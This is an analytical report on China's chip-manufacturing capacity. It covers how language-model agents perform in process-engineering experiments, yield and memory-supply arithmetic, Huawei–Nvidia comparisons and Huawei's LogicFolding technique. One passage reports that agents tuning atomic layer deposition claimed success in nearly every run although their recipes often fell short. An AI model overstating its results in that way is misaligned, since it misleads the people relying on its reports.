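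These projects show that Chinese engineers can make Ascend chips useful for demanding work, but they don't show how much frontier models contributed. Compute also remains scarce. In December Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. He gave it that score even though, he said, a redesign of the model and its use of hardware had made it 55 times more efficient within two months (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

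## Process engineering and yield in the factory

Raising a factory's yield, unlike writing better kernels, increases the number of accelerators it makes. This is the job of process engineers. Specialised machine-learning programs have helped them for years, and researchers have recently tried language models on parts of the job, mostly in simulation. These experiments did not measure any effect on a working factory's yield, so any such effect has to be inferred from how well the models did at the separate tasks.

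### Recipes and defects

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in the factory. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) report in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* that nearly half use plasma, an electrically charged gas. They work at Lam Research, an American company that makes machines for etching and for depositing thin films. Romano (2025), in *Etching*, describes etching by knocking atoms off the surface with ions and by reacting them with a chemical.

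Each machine follows a recipe, a list of settings for one step. A recipe for a plasma etch sets the pressure, electrical power, gas flows and wafer temperature, and a recipe for an exposure sets the dose of light and the focus. The settings affect one another. To etch a deep hole in silicon dioxide, for example, engineers use gases that remove the oxide but also leave a Teflon-like film, which protects the walls of the hole. Too much film stops the etching, and too little lets the hole grow too wide. There may be trillions of possible combinations, but engineers usually test only about a hundred, because each test costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, the machine time and the electron microscopy.

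Once production starts, engineers trace defects to their causes. A particle may have fallen from a chamber wall, or a machine may have drifted and started depositing a film slightly too thick. Sometimes the fault shows up only weeks later, when finished chips fail an electrical test. Engineers then check which machines the bad wafers passed through, compare the machines' records and test the likely causes on new wafers.

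### How defect density sets yield

The simplest formula for yield is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The expected yield is exp(−AD), where A is the area of the chip and D is the defect density, the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The formula assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a chip of 6 square centimetres has 1.8 defects on average, and its chance of having none is exp(−1.8), or about 17 per cent. If engineers cut the defect density to 0.2, the average falls to 1.2 and the yield rises to about 30 per cent, so each wafer gives 82 per cent more working chips.

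| Defects per square cm | Yield of a 1 square cm chip | Yield of a 6 square cm chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% |

Accelerators are among the largest chips, so they gain the most from a cleaner process. Factories with many defects also gain more than clean ones. For 6-square-centimetre chips, cutting the defect density by a tenth gives 20 per cent more working chips if the density starts at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, but only 6 per cent more if it starts at 0.1.

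Real yields are usually higher than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so more chips escape them, and designers often include spare arithmetic units so the firm can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. Both effects also make the gain from a cleaner process smaller than in the table.

Defects from all the steps add up, so finding and fixing one faulty step raises yield far more than improving an ordinary one. If 500 steps each add 0.0006 fatal defects per square centimetre, the total is 0.3, and perfecting one of them barely changes the yield. But a single faulty step that adds 0.1 accounts for the whole difference between a yield of 30 per cent and one of 17 per cent.

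### Machine learning already in use

Most AI in chip factories is specialised machine learning, trained on one kind of data for one task. Fault-detection systems monitor each machine's pressure, gas flow and power and raise an alarm when a reading looks abnormal. *Artificial-Neural-Network-Driven Innovations in Time-Varying Process Diagnosis of Low-K Oxide Deposition* describes how engineers combine such readings with virtual metrology. In virtual metrology, a program estimates the result of a process step from sensor data, so engineers do not have to rely on measuring a sample of wafers afterwards.

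Other programs classify images of defects. *Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes one that IBM researchers tested on more than 7,400 electron-microscope images from the company's factory in Albany, New York. It distinguished 11 types of defect with over 90 per cent accuracy after training on fewer than 15 images of each type. According to *EPreNet*, engineers use deep learning in etching to choose settings, monitor machines for drift and predict the shape of the etched feature.

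Lithography engineers also fit neural networks and simpler formulas to measurements of how the light-sensitive resist and etching change a pattern. *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology* notes that factories widely use such models, even though the models do not explain the physics.

A recipient can build all of these programs with its own data and free software. A general language model adds the ability to read a manual, write and run code, compare a picture with a machine's log, and start on a new problem with some knowledge of physics and chemistry.

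### The Lam Research etching contest

In 2023, before today's AI agents existed, Lam Research tested how far algorithms could replace engineers in finding a process recipe. Kanarik and colleagues simulated one step, the etching of a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, because real wafers would have been expensive and too variable for a fair contest. Each player, human or algorithm, chose 11 settings, and the simulator returned six measurements and a cross-section image of the hole. Players had to meet all the targets at the lowest cost, with a notional charge of $1,000 for each recipe and another $1,000 for each batch of recipes. A random recipe had a 0.003 per cent chance of meeting the targets.

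Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The best engineer met the targets for $105,000. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. All six improved quickly at first and then struggled to meet all the targets at once.

Kanarik and colleagues then ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation through the game 100 times each. This method builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching and beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. One run was allowed to continue past the engineer's total cost, and it met the targets after spending $739,000.

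Combining an engineer with an algorithm worked better than using either alone. The best engineer first narrowed the range of settings, and an algorithm then took over. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median cost was $52,000, about half of what the engineer had spent alone. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little guidance, and a later one wasted money on the engineer's slow final adjustments. However, the contest covered only one simulated step, and the researchers found the best handover point by trying five, whereas a real project would have to guess it.

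Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at Lam, later tried a different kind of specialised program in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*. They trained a small neural network to work backwards from the desired hole to the settings, and it succeeded in five tries. They compare this with at least 20 for an engineer and algorithm combined and 84 for a senior engineer. But those two figures come from the 2023 contest, and they tested their own network on synthetic data, so the results are not directly comparable. The network also had to practise on a simulation of the machine, which a factory could build only if it had enough data.

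### Language models as recipe writers

The algorithms in the Lam contest wasted their early experiments because they started with no information about etching. A language model has at least textbook knowledge of it, so it might be able to choose the first experiments in the engineer's place.

An experiment outside chipmaking had a similar result. In *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026), a language model that wrote whole recipes by itself did best in 14 of 24 categories after five tries. After 20 tries, it had fallen behind a method in which the language model set up the search and Bayesian optimisation did the tuning. The researchers conclude that the language model is most reliable for choosing what to vary, and Bayesian optimisation for finding how much to vary it.

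Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on a simulation of atomic layer deposition, a chipmaking process that builds up a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each dose has to last until the gas has covered the surface, but any longer wastes time. The agents reported success in nearly every run. But when they started from very short doses on a slow-reacting process, their final recipes grew the film at only 92 per cent (o3) and 86 per cent (GPT-5) of the full rate on average, because they had often stopped too early. From a longer starting dose, both reached 99 per cent. Newer models may be better at judging when to stop.

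The best evidence comes from *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic's Claude wrote recipes for a real sputtering machine at Zhejiang University in China. Such a machine knocks atoms off a block of material so that they settle on a surface as a film. The product was an X-ray mirror made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. Each pair had to be 6.85 nm thick, and the team accepted an average error of up to 3 per cent.

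The agent received deposition rates from the laboratory's records, calculated how long to deposit each layer and wrote the recipe in the machine's own language. In the first two mirrors, the layer pairs were about 20 per cent too thick because the machine was depositing carbon 30 per cent faster than the recorded rate. After receiving the measurements, the agent worked out new rates, allowing for a delay of about six seconds before each layer began to build up. Its next mirror was 2.26 per cent off target, and the one after that was 0.79 per cent off. Model usage cost $42.28 in total.

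The agent also made mistakes. It used a ruthenium deposition rate measured on very thin layers for a much thicker base layer. The machine deposited a third less than that rate predicted, and the agent kept the setting even after measurements showed the shortfall. It once ran a full recipe on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and the agent could not see this. People loaded the samples and took the measurements, and they amended the agent's instructions seven times.

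The team had planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe in the new software but did not, so the experiment cannot show whether the agent did better than an engineer. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software. Still, the agent corrected a faulty process on physical equipment after seeing only a few results, which is a routine part of a process engineer's work. A chip factory has to make such corrections across hundreds of steps that affect one another.

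### Mask correction

Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so sharp corners print rounded and narrow lines print too short. Engineers compensate by distorting the shapes on the mask, which is called optical proximity correction. The correction software follows a recipe. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general settings may take only a few dozen lines, but the rules for particular shapes can run to tens of thousands. Adding a rule to fix one shape can make another print badly.

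Li and colleagues, most of them at ShanghaiTech University, built an agent that edits these recipes. It examines the largest printing errors, changes a general setting or adds a local rule, and runs Siemens' commercial correction software to test the effect. It records what worked and under which conditions.

The agent had ten tries at each of 20 small patterns. On the layer that forms the transistors' gates, it cut the largest edge-position error from an average of 18.3 nm to 5.4 nm. On the first metal layer, it cut the error from 22.1 nm to 15.7 nm. Bayesian optimisation reduced these errors only to 17.9 nm and 21.8 nm. Simpler agents using the same language model got no lower than 16.5 nm on the gate layer, so most of the gain there came from the tools and notes around the model.

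The language model in these tests was Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model that ran on four Nvidia GPUs. Six other models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also improved the recipes, but none got below 7.7 nm on the gate layer. These results may understate what frontier models can add, because the team did not use the companies' strongest models and turned reasoning off or down for several of them.

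The tests ran entirely in simulation, with an academic design kit for a 45 nm process. Corrections for a 7 nm process are much harder, especially for a factory without EUV that has to split one pattern across several masks. A recipient would also need a domestic replacement for the Siemens software or a licence to use it.

### Device simulation

Before a factory builds a new transistor, engineers simulate how current will flow through it. The simulation software uses its own scripting language, which has few public examples for a language model to learn from. *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity* (2026) shows that a specialised model can still learn to write working scripts.

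In *AgenticTCAD*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model to write simulation scripts and used DeepSeek V3.1 to choose the transistor's dimensions and other properties. In 25 rounds and 4.2 hours, the system found a design that met an industry roadmap's 2 nm targets for current, leakage and switching. An expert needed 7.1 days and 5,120 simulations, run across five software licences.

On each licence, one of the expert's simulations took about ten minutes, the same as one of the agent's rounds, so the agent's whole saving came from running fewer simulations. Judging by the total, the expert seems to have worked systematically through many combinations, and an engineer who searched more selectively might have narrowed the gap.

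The agent also needed exact targets. When the researchers told it only to raise the current and reduce the leakage, its best design still leaked nearly ten times too much. No factory made the transistor, and the Synopsys simulator would first need calibration against a real process. A quick design for a 2 nm transistor is of little immediate use to a factory working at 7 nm, though the same method could help it adjust the transistors it already makes.

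### Defect images and equipment logs

A model that handles both images and text can suggest which machine caused a ring of failed chips around the edge of a wafer, while an ordinary classifier can only label the ring. In *WaferSAGE*, Xu and Lian (2026) of Hua Hong Grace, a Chinese contract chipmaker, wanted to run such a model inside the factory. They write that factories forbid staff to send wafer images to outside cloud services.

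Researchers used a frontier company's model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, only to prepare training material. Gemini wrote descriptions of wafer maps from public collections, and the researchers turned these into questions and answers for training a small open-weight Qwen model. On a ten-point scale, the small model's score rose from about 4.0 to 6.5, close to Gemini's own 7.1. Gemini had also drafted the reference answers, which may have favoured both Gemini and a model trained on its text. A factory can keep using the small model even if Google later cuts off access to Gemini.

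Researchers have also built agents that bring together different kinds of evidence. The agents in *SemiFA* (2026) combine defect images with machine data and draft a failure report. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an agent that plans an investigation and looks up earlier cases.

A general model could probably add more to finding a faulty process step than to sorting images, which specialised programs already do well. The evidence may be scattered among images, machine logs and engineers' notes, and an agent can write the code to compare the histories of thousands of wafers. This gives engineers a list of possible causes sooner, but they still have to confirm the cause on new wafers, which can take months if the test requires more than a few process steps.

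Chinese authorities are encouraging factories to adopt such systems. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, from the national industry ministry (MIIT), covers large models in semiconductors and other industries and particularly emphasises agents. In August 2026, local authorities in Beijing announced a policy that covers chip design, wafer fabrication, equipment and materials (Li, 2026, *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging*).

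### Tacit knowledge and the factory's own data

Much of the skill in a chip factory is tacit knowledge that nobody has fully written down. Engineers learn it through years of practice, each machine has its own quirks, and companies keep their process data secret. Someone who had read every published paper on etching still could not run an etching line well. On this argument, a language model trained mostly on public text lacks the knowledge that a struggling factory needs.

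The experiments give this argument some support. All six engineers in the Lam contest had doctorates, yet the experienced ones worked at half the cost. Language models also produce plans that don't fit the factory. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) lists errors such as steps that the available machines cannot perform, sequences that break limits on heat or contamination, and settings outside the factory's approved range. It recommends pairing the model with a program that checks every plan against the factory's rules.

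Written records do not fully solve the problem either. Penkov and colleagues found that their laboratory's page of deposition rates omitted the ruthenium and carbon mirrors. The best earlier mirror had no recipe file or log, and someone had attached one analysis to the wrong sample. Three of the amendments to the agent's instructions supplied process knowledge missing from the records, such as the need to confirm that the plasma had lit for both materials before deposition.

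Supporters of AI in factories can reply that a recipient does not need a model with this knowledge built in, because its own factory can supply the data. *FAB-Bench* (2026) tests a simple version of this, in which a model looks up passages in a factory's private documents before answering a question. Measurements can even make up for knowledge that nobody has. The agent in the mirror experiment had no explanation for the change in the carbon rate, but it corrected the recipe using measurements of two mirrors.

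This reply is convincing for a process that already runs, because engineers know what result they want, have past data to search and can measure each correction. It is much weaker for a process that the factory has never run, because the model has no records to work from and every experiment uses wafers and machine time. China has working production lines that can supply records, whereas Russia and Iran have no advanced factory.

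If Chinese factories refuse to send their data abroad, they cannot use an American frontier model, however capable, for the most valuable work, which depends on that data. They can instead run open-weight models on site, as Xu and Lian did, and the results in mask correction and device simulation suggest that Chinese models are already good enough to be useful. Access to a frontier model would then matter mainly for problems that engineers can describe without revealing secrets, and for preparing training material.

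### Help with building the machines

A recipient that cannot buy a manufacturing machine might use models to help build one. *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits* describes a machine that presses a pattern into liquid resist instead of projecting it with light. Building such a machine takes many different skills, because it needs a stage that positions the wafer with nanometre precision, temperature control to within a hundredth of a degree, protection from particles and automatic wafer handling.

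The machine's developers built prototypes at the University of Texas at Austin and then intermediate products at a specialist company, Molecular Imprints. For the production version, Molecular Imprints worked with Canon, which had experience making steppers, a common type of lithography machine. The machine had to be reliable, since one failure can halt a production line in a factory that cost billions of dollars.

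Models could take on some of this work, especially the control software. Penkov and colleagues cite a project in which frontier models designed the control system for a scanning helium microscope, although its developers assessed the result only qualitatively. Agents could also run simulations, analyse test results and search the literature for alternatives to parts the recipient cannot import.

Like the X-ray mirrors, the mirrors in an EUV lithography machine consist of many pairs of thin layers, usually molybdenum and silicon, with each pair about 7 nm thick. A laboratory could use an agent in much the same way to tune this coating. But an EUV mirror also needs a curved, almost atomically smooth surface and an even coating across all of it. The agent's best X-ray mirror, made on a piece of glass, met its target for average thickness, but the thickness of the pairs still changed by 1.6 per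 cent from the first to the last.

Most of the remaining difficulty is the physical work of making parts to the required tolerance, assembling them, measuring the errors and building the next version. A model can reduce the number of versions by catching design mistakes early, but it cannot supply a precision workshop or an experienced optics firm. It may help sooner with machines a factory already owns, by diagnosing faults, rewriting control software and retuning recipes as the equipment ages.

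## Lithography, wafers and memory as limits on output

An accelerator needs a working processor and working memory in the same package, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. In 2026 China was short of both, and Huawei's memory shortage was worse than its processor shortage. Better yields therefore add accelerators only if they increase the supply of the scarcer part. Designers can also change the chip so that it needs less of that part, and extra design labour might raise output most in this way.

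### The smaller of two supplies

Leaving aside losses in packaging, the number of accelerators a country can make is:

accelerators = min(P, M)

P is the number of accelerator packages that a country's working processor dies could fill in a year, and M is the number that its working memory could fill. Suppose P is 1,000,000 but M is only 600,000.

| Case | P | M | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
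| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Processor yield doubles | 2,000,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Memory yield doubles | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Both double | 2,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |

Doubling the processor yield produces only spare processors, but doubling the memory yield adds 400,000 accelerators. That brings output to 1,000,000, where the supply of processors becomes the limit. Further improvements in memory then add no accelerators until the country makes more processors.

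A designer can raise M, the number of packages the memory supply can fill, without changing the factory. If a new version of the chip needs a third less memory, the same supply fills 900,000 packages instead of 600,000. Packaging losses then reduce output. At the 80 per cent packaging yield that the research group Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, 600,000 complete sets of parts become 480,000 accelerators.

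Firms can also stockpile parts, so a shortage may take a year or more to show. Russia and Iran make neither advanced processors nor HBM, so however good their chip designs are, they will have almost none of either beyond what they can buy or smuggle.

### How many advanced wafers China can make

Published estimates differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February Nikkei report that gave a figure of fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably also a month, for the whole country. Nikkei's sources described a target of 100,000 within one to two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. The estimates may differ partly because SemiAnalysis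 counted capacity and Nikkei counted actual output.

SMIC has little spare capacity. Its factories, including those for older chips, ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was raising its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

Yields on SMIC's advanced lines are low. Tom's Hardware reports that only about one in five of the accelerator dies SMIC makes for Huawei's rival Cambricon meets its specification. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar processes. The longer wait gives SMIC's engineers far fewer chances a year to learn from the results.

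By a rough calculation, wafer supply alone would limit Huawei's output of accelerators and phone processors in 2026 if it had fewer than about 17,000 wafers a month. The Ascend 950, its main accelerator of 2026, has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and roughly 140 such dies fit on a wafer. If the yield were 20 per cent, as at Cambricon, a wafer would give 28 working dies, enough for 14 accelerators. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just over a million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take about 6,400 wafers a month. If Huawei also needed 40 million phone processors a year, at 140 square millimetres each and a yield of 70 per cent, those would take about 10,600 more wafers a month.

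Huawei alone would then use most of the country's advanced wafers on Nikkei's estimate, but on SemiAnalysis's estimate Huawei would leave more than two-thirds of SMIC's capacity for others. Huawei could therefore be short of memory while smaller firms are short of wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design ability.

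Other Chinese companies are also adding capacity. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that SMIC is licensing its two newest 7 nm processes to the Hua Hong group on the government's instructions. According to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong should produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is adding two dedicated factories of its own, and Tom's Hardware reports that they could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines.

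### Fine patterns without EUV

Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. They measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV.

Current in a modern transistor runs through thin ridges of silicon called fins. On SMIC's N+3 process, the fins are about 32 nm apart, too close for DUV light to print directly. SMIC appears to print guide lines 128 nm apart, coat their sides with a thin film and then remove the guide lines, which leaves two lines of film for every line printed. Repeating the coating and removal leaves four, about 32 nm apart.

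SMIC also uses this fourfold method for the finest metal wiring, where TSMC's N6 needs only a twofold one. Each round needs extra masks, and a small misalignment between two patterns can ruin the result. The finished chips are also inefficient by current standards. The fastest core in the Huawei processor draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more work on 1 watt. Apple has a newer process and better core designs, so the process accounts for only part of that gap.

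Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre with its next process by packing the cells more tightly, though more layers would need quadruple patterning. Moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer might later raise that to about 164 million. They expect each step to cost more and leave less margin for error. TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, already reaches about 224 million, according to Epoch AI.

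A domestic EUV machine would remove this limit, but Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Until then, it expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2026 that China still could not make 5 nm chips at scale.

China has bought most of the other equipment it needs. By the committee's count, Chinese buyers paid ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and other large foreign toolmakers $38 billion for equipment and servicing in 2024. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. Chinese factories have also upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, well enough to keep up 7 nm production. Domestic firms such as Naura and AMEC supply etching, deposition and cleaning tools, but lag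 behind foreign makers in most categories. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the US Senate in favour of tighter controls, Feith (2026) complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China the tools, parts and servicing it needs to expand.

These purchases make the higher capacity targets more believable. They also mean that advanced wafer output depends much more on what foreign suppliers are allowed to sell and repair than on how quickly Chinese engineers work.

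### Memory for the Ascend chips

CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which manufacturers build HBM. It plans to start making HBM3E, which brings in most of the world's HBM revenue. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the plans, puts the yield, or share of chips that work, at 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of those people said in late October that limited production would begin within two months. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3.

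CXMT is going ahead with AI memory production because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. The United States tightened its controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, and unofficial supplies can cost several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese firms have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, adds that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

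If CXMT could raise its yield from 25 per cent to SK Hynix's 70 per cent, it would get 2.8 times as many working parts from the same wafers. A rise to 35 per cent would give it 40 per cent more. A process engineer with a capable model could therefore increase accelerator output more by working at CXMT than at SMIC, at least while memory is the scarcer part.

CXMT does not lack wafers. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 9 per cent a year later, according to *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026). Morgan Stanley estimates that it could process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15 per cent of the world total. SemiAnalysis expects its HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. But an analyst quoted by Chen calls the remaining technical gap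 "hard to close".

Until now Huawei has relied heavily on foreign parts. The Decoder reports that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made processor dies by circumventing export controls. Chinese firms also bought some 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, before the American controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026, when the memory stockpile should run out.

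| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

On these figures, only 16 per cent of the year's chips have Chinese HBM, and even that may be an overestimate. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, wrote on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative.

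Other counts of Ascend output are hard to compare. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole range. Each 910C contains two dies, so the two figures are in different units. The House committee cites American officials who thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The officials may have left out chips built from the stock of TSMC dies.

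Huawei says it has its own memory. TrendForce reports that Huawei calls the memory in the 950PR HiBL 1.0 and that in the 950DT HiZQ 2.0, and describes both as HBM, but has not disclosed where or how they are made. Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM, because in a picture said to show the 950PR, the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies for HBM, which needs thousands of very short wires. Epoch AI thinks the modules are more like the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity.

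### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

According to makers' specifications compared by Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 has a peak speed of 13.5 quadrillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, 6.75 times the 2 quadrillion of Huawei's Ascend 950. With 8-bit numbers, the 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027 and thinks Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

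Feith cites similar figures from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and forecast a lead of perhaps 17 times by 2027. McGuire was writing in defence of export controls, but Huawei's own figures give the same result.

Huawei prefers to compare whole systems. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, presented the company's plans for very large groups of linked chips. According to Converge Digest, Xu said that one of them, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, 15 times the memory and 62 times the bandwidth between chips. The SuperPoD has 8,192 accelerators, and the NVL144 has 72 (its name counts the two dies in each). Huawei thus uses about 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power, so each Nvidia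 chip is about 17 times as powerful as each Huawei chip.

The gap is much smaller for work that depends on memory speed. The 950DT moves 4 trillion bytes a second and Nvidia's B300 moves 8 trillion. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. In practice, Nvidia's better software probably widens both gaps.

Total computing power depends on both the performance of each chip and the number produced, so differences in the two multiply. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal about 880,000 H100 chips and Nvidia's to equal 23 million, which puts Huawei's output below 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, another US think tank, estimates a lower share. Feith reports its figures as the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips from Huawei and 6.89 million from the United States, which puts Huawei's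 output at about 1 to 2 per cent of the US total.

### Smaller dies, bigger packages and linked systems

Huawei's designers have already adapted to SMIC's defects by using smaller dies. The 910C had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives 14 per cent for the larger die and 30 per cent for the smaller. Allowing for the number of dies that fit on a wafer, the smaller die gives more than twice as much working silicon per wafer, but each accelerator has 40 per cent less processor area.

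Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process is only about 20 per cent denser, so most of the fourfold gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package, roughly 3.3 times as much if nothing else changes. With a fixed supply of wafers and an unchanged yield, Huawei would make only about 30 per cent as many chips, and total computing power would rise by only the 20 per cent that comes from the denser process. Larger packages also have more parts that could be defective and ruin the whole package.

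Linking more chips together helps a laboratory that needs one very large machine, but it does not increase the number of chips the country makes. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* lists the Atlas 950 at 128 racks on 1,000 square metres of floor. By Huawei's own comparison, seven Nvidia racks would do slightly more computing.

The larger system also needs many more switches and optical links, which use power and fail more often than the copper wiring inside one rack. Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot provide that for thousands of chips, so it connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the whole system. Messages between distant chips may have to queue, so software has to keep most traffic between nearby chips.

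Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. They consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Engineers can spread the experts over many weak chips, which exchange mostly very short messages. Huawei has not published figures showing how well its network handles heavier traffic. The extra electricity is probably the easiest drawback for China to manage, since Feith counts enormous energy resources among the country's strengths.

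### LogicFolding and the Tau Scaling Law

On 25 May 2026, Huawei's He Tingbo proposed what the company calls the Tau Scaling Law. Huawei (2026) suggests measuring progress in chips by time instead of transistor size, the industry's traditional measure. Tau (τ) is the time a system takes to move and process data, and designers can shorten it anywhere from a single wire to a network of thousands of chips. Despite its name, the law is a design goal. Ahmad and Wagner point out that other companies already use much the same approach, called system-technology co-optimisation.

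LogicFolding, the main new technique, splits a block of logic into two layers. The factory makes each layer on its own wafer and bonds the two face to face. A signal that would have crossed a wide stretch of the chip can instead travel a short vertical distance between layers. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* explains that this shortens the distance between storage elements, so the clock can run faster. The chip also needs fewer buffers, the small amplifiers that push signals along long wires.

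Huawei reports that its first folded phone processor, from 2026, has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41 per cent less power and reaches a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed. The company aims to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

Huawei's density figures need careful reading because the company counts the transistors in both layers but only one layer's area. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to AMD's MI450X, a stacked accelerator due in 2026, and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with the 295 million they give for Huawei's 2031 target. Folding also does not increase the number of transistors per wafer, since a chip with two layers uses twice the silicon. It can add to a country's total computing power only through higher clock speeds and lower power consumption.

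Yield is a more serious problem. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. A two-layer stack works only if both dies work, so if the factory bonds whole wafers without sorting the dies first, about half of the stacks will work. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die would have a yield of 12 per cent, and only 1 or 2 per cent of the stacks would work. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid much of this loss, but the factory would then have to align and attach them one by one.

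Heat is also harder to remove, because an accelerator uses hundreds of watts where a phone processor uses perhaps 10, and stacking puts one hot layer on top of another. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026) raises doubts about cooling and design software. Cao reports that software that can lay out several layers together is still at an early stage in China. Futurum Group's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel* calls Huawei's claim to place connections 1.5 micrometres apart in production significant if it holds up, but says that TSMC and Intel keep a commanding lead in process technology.

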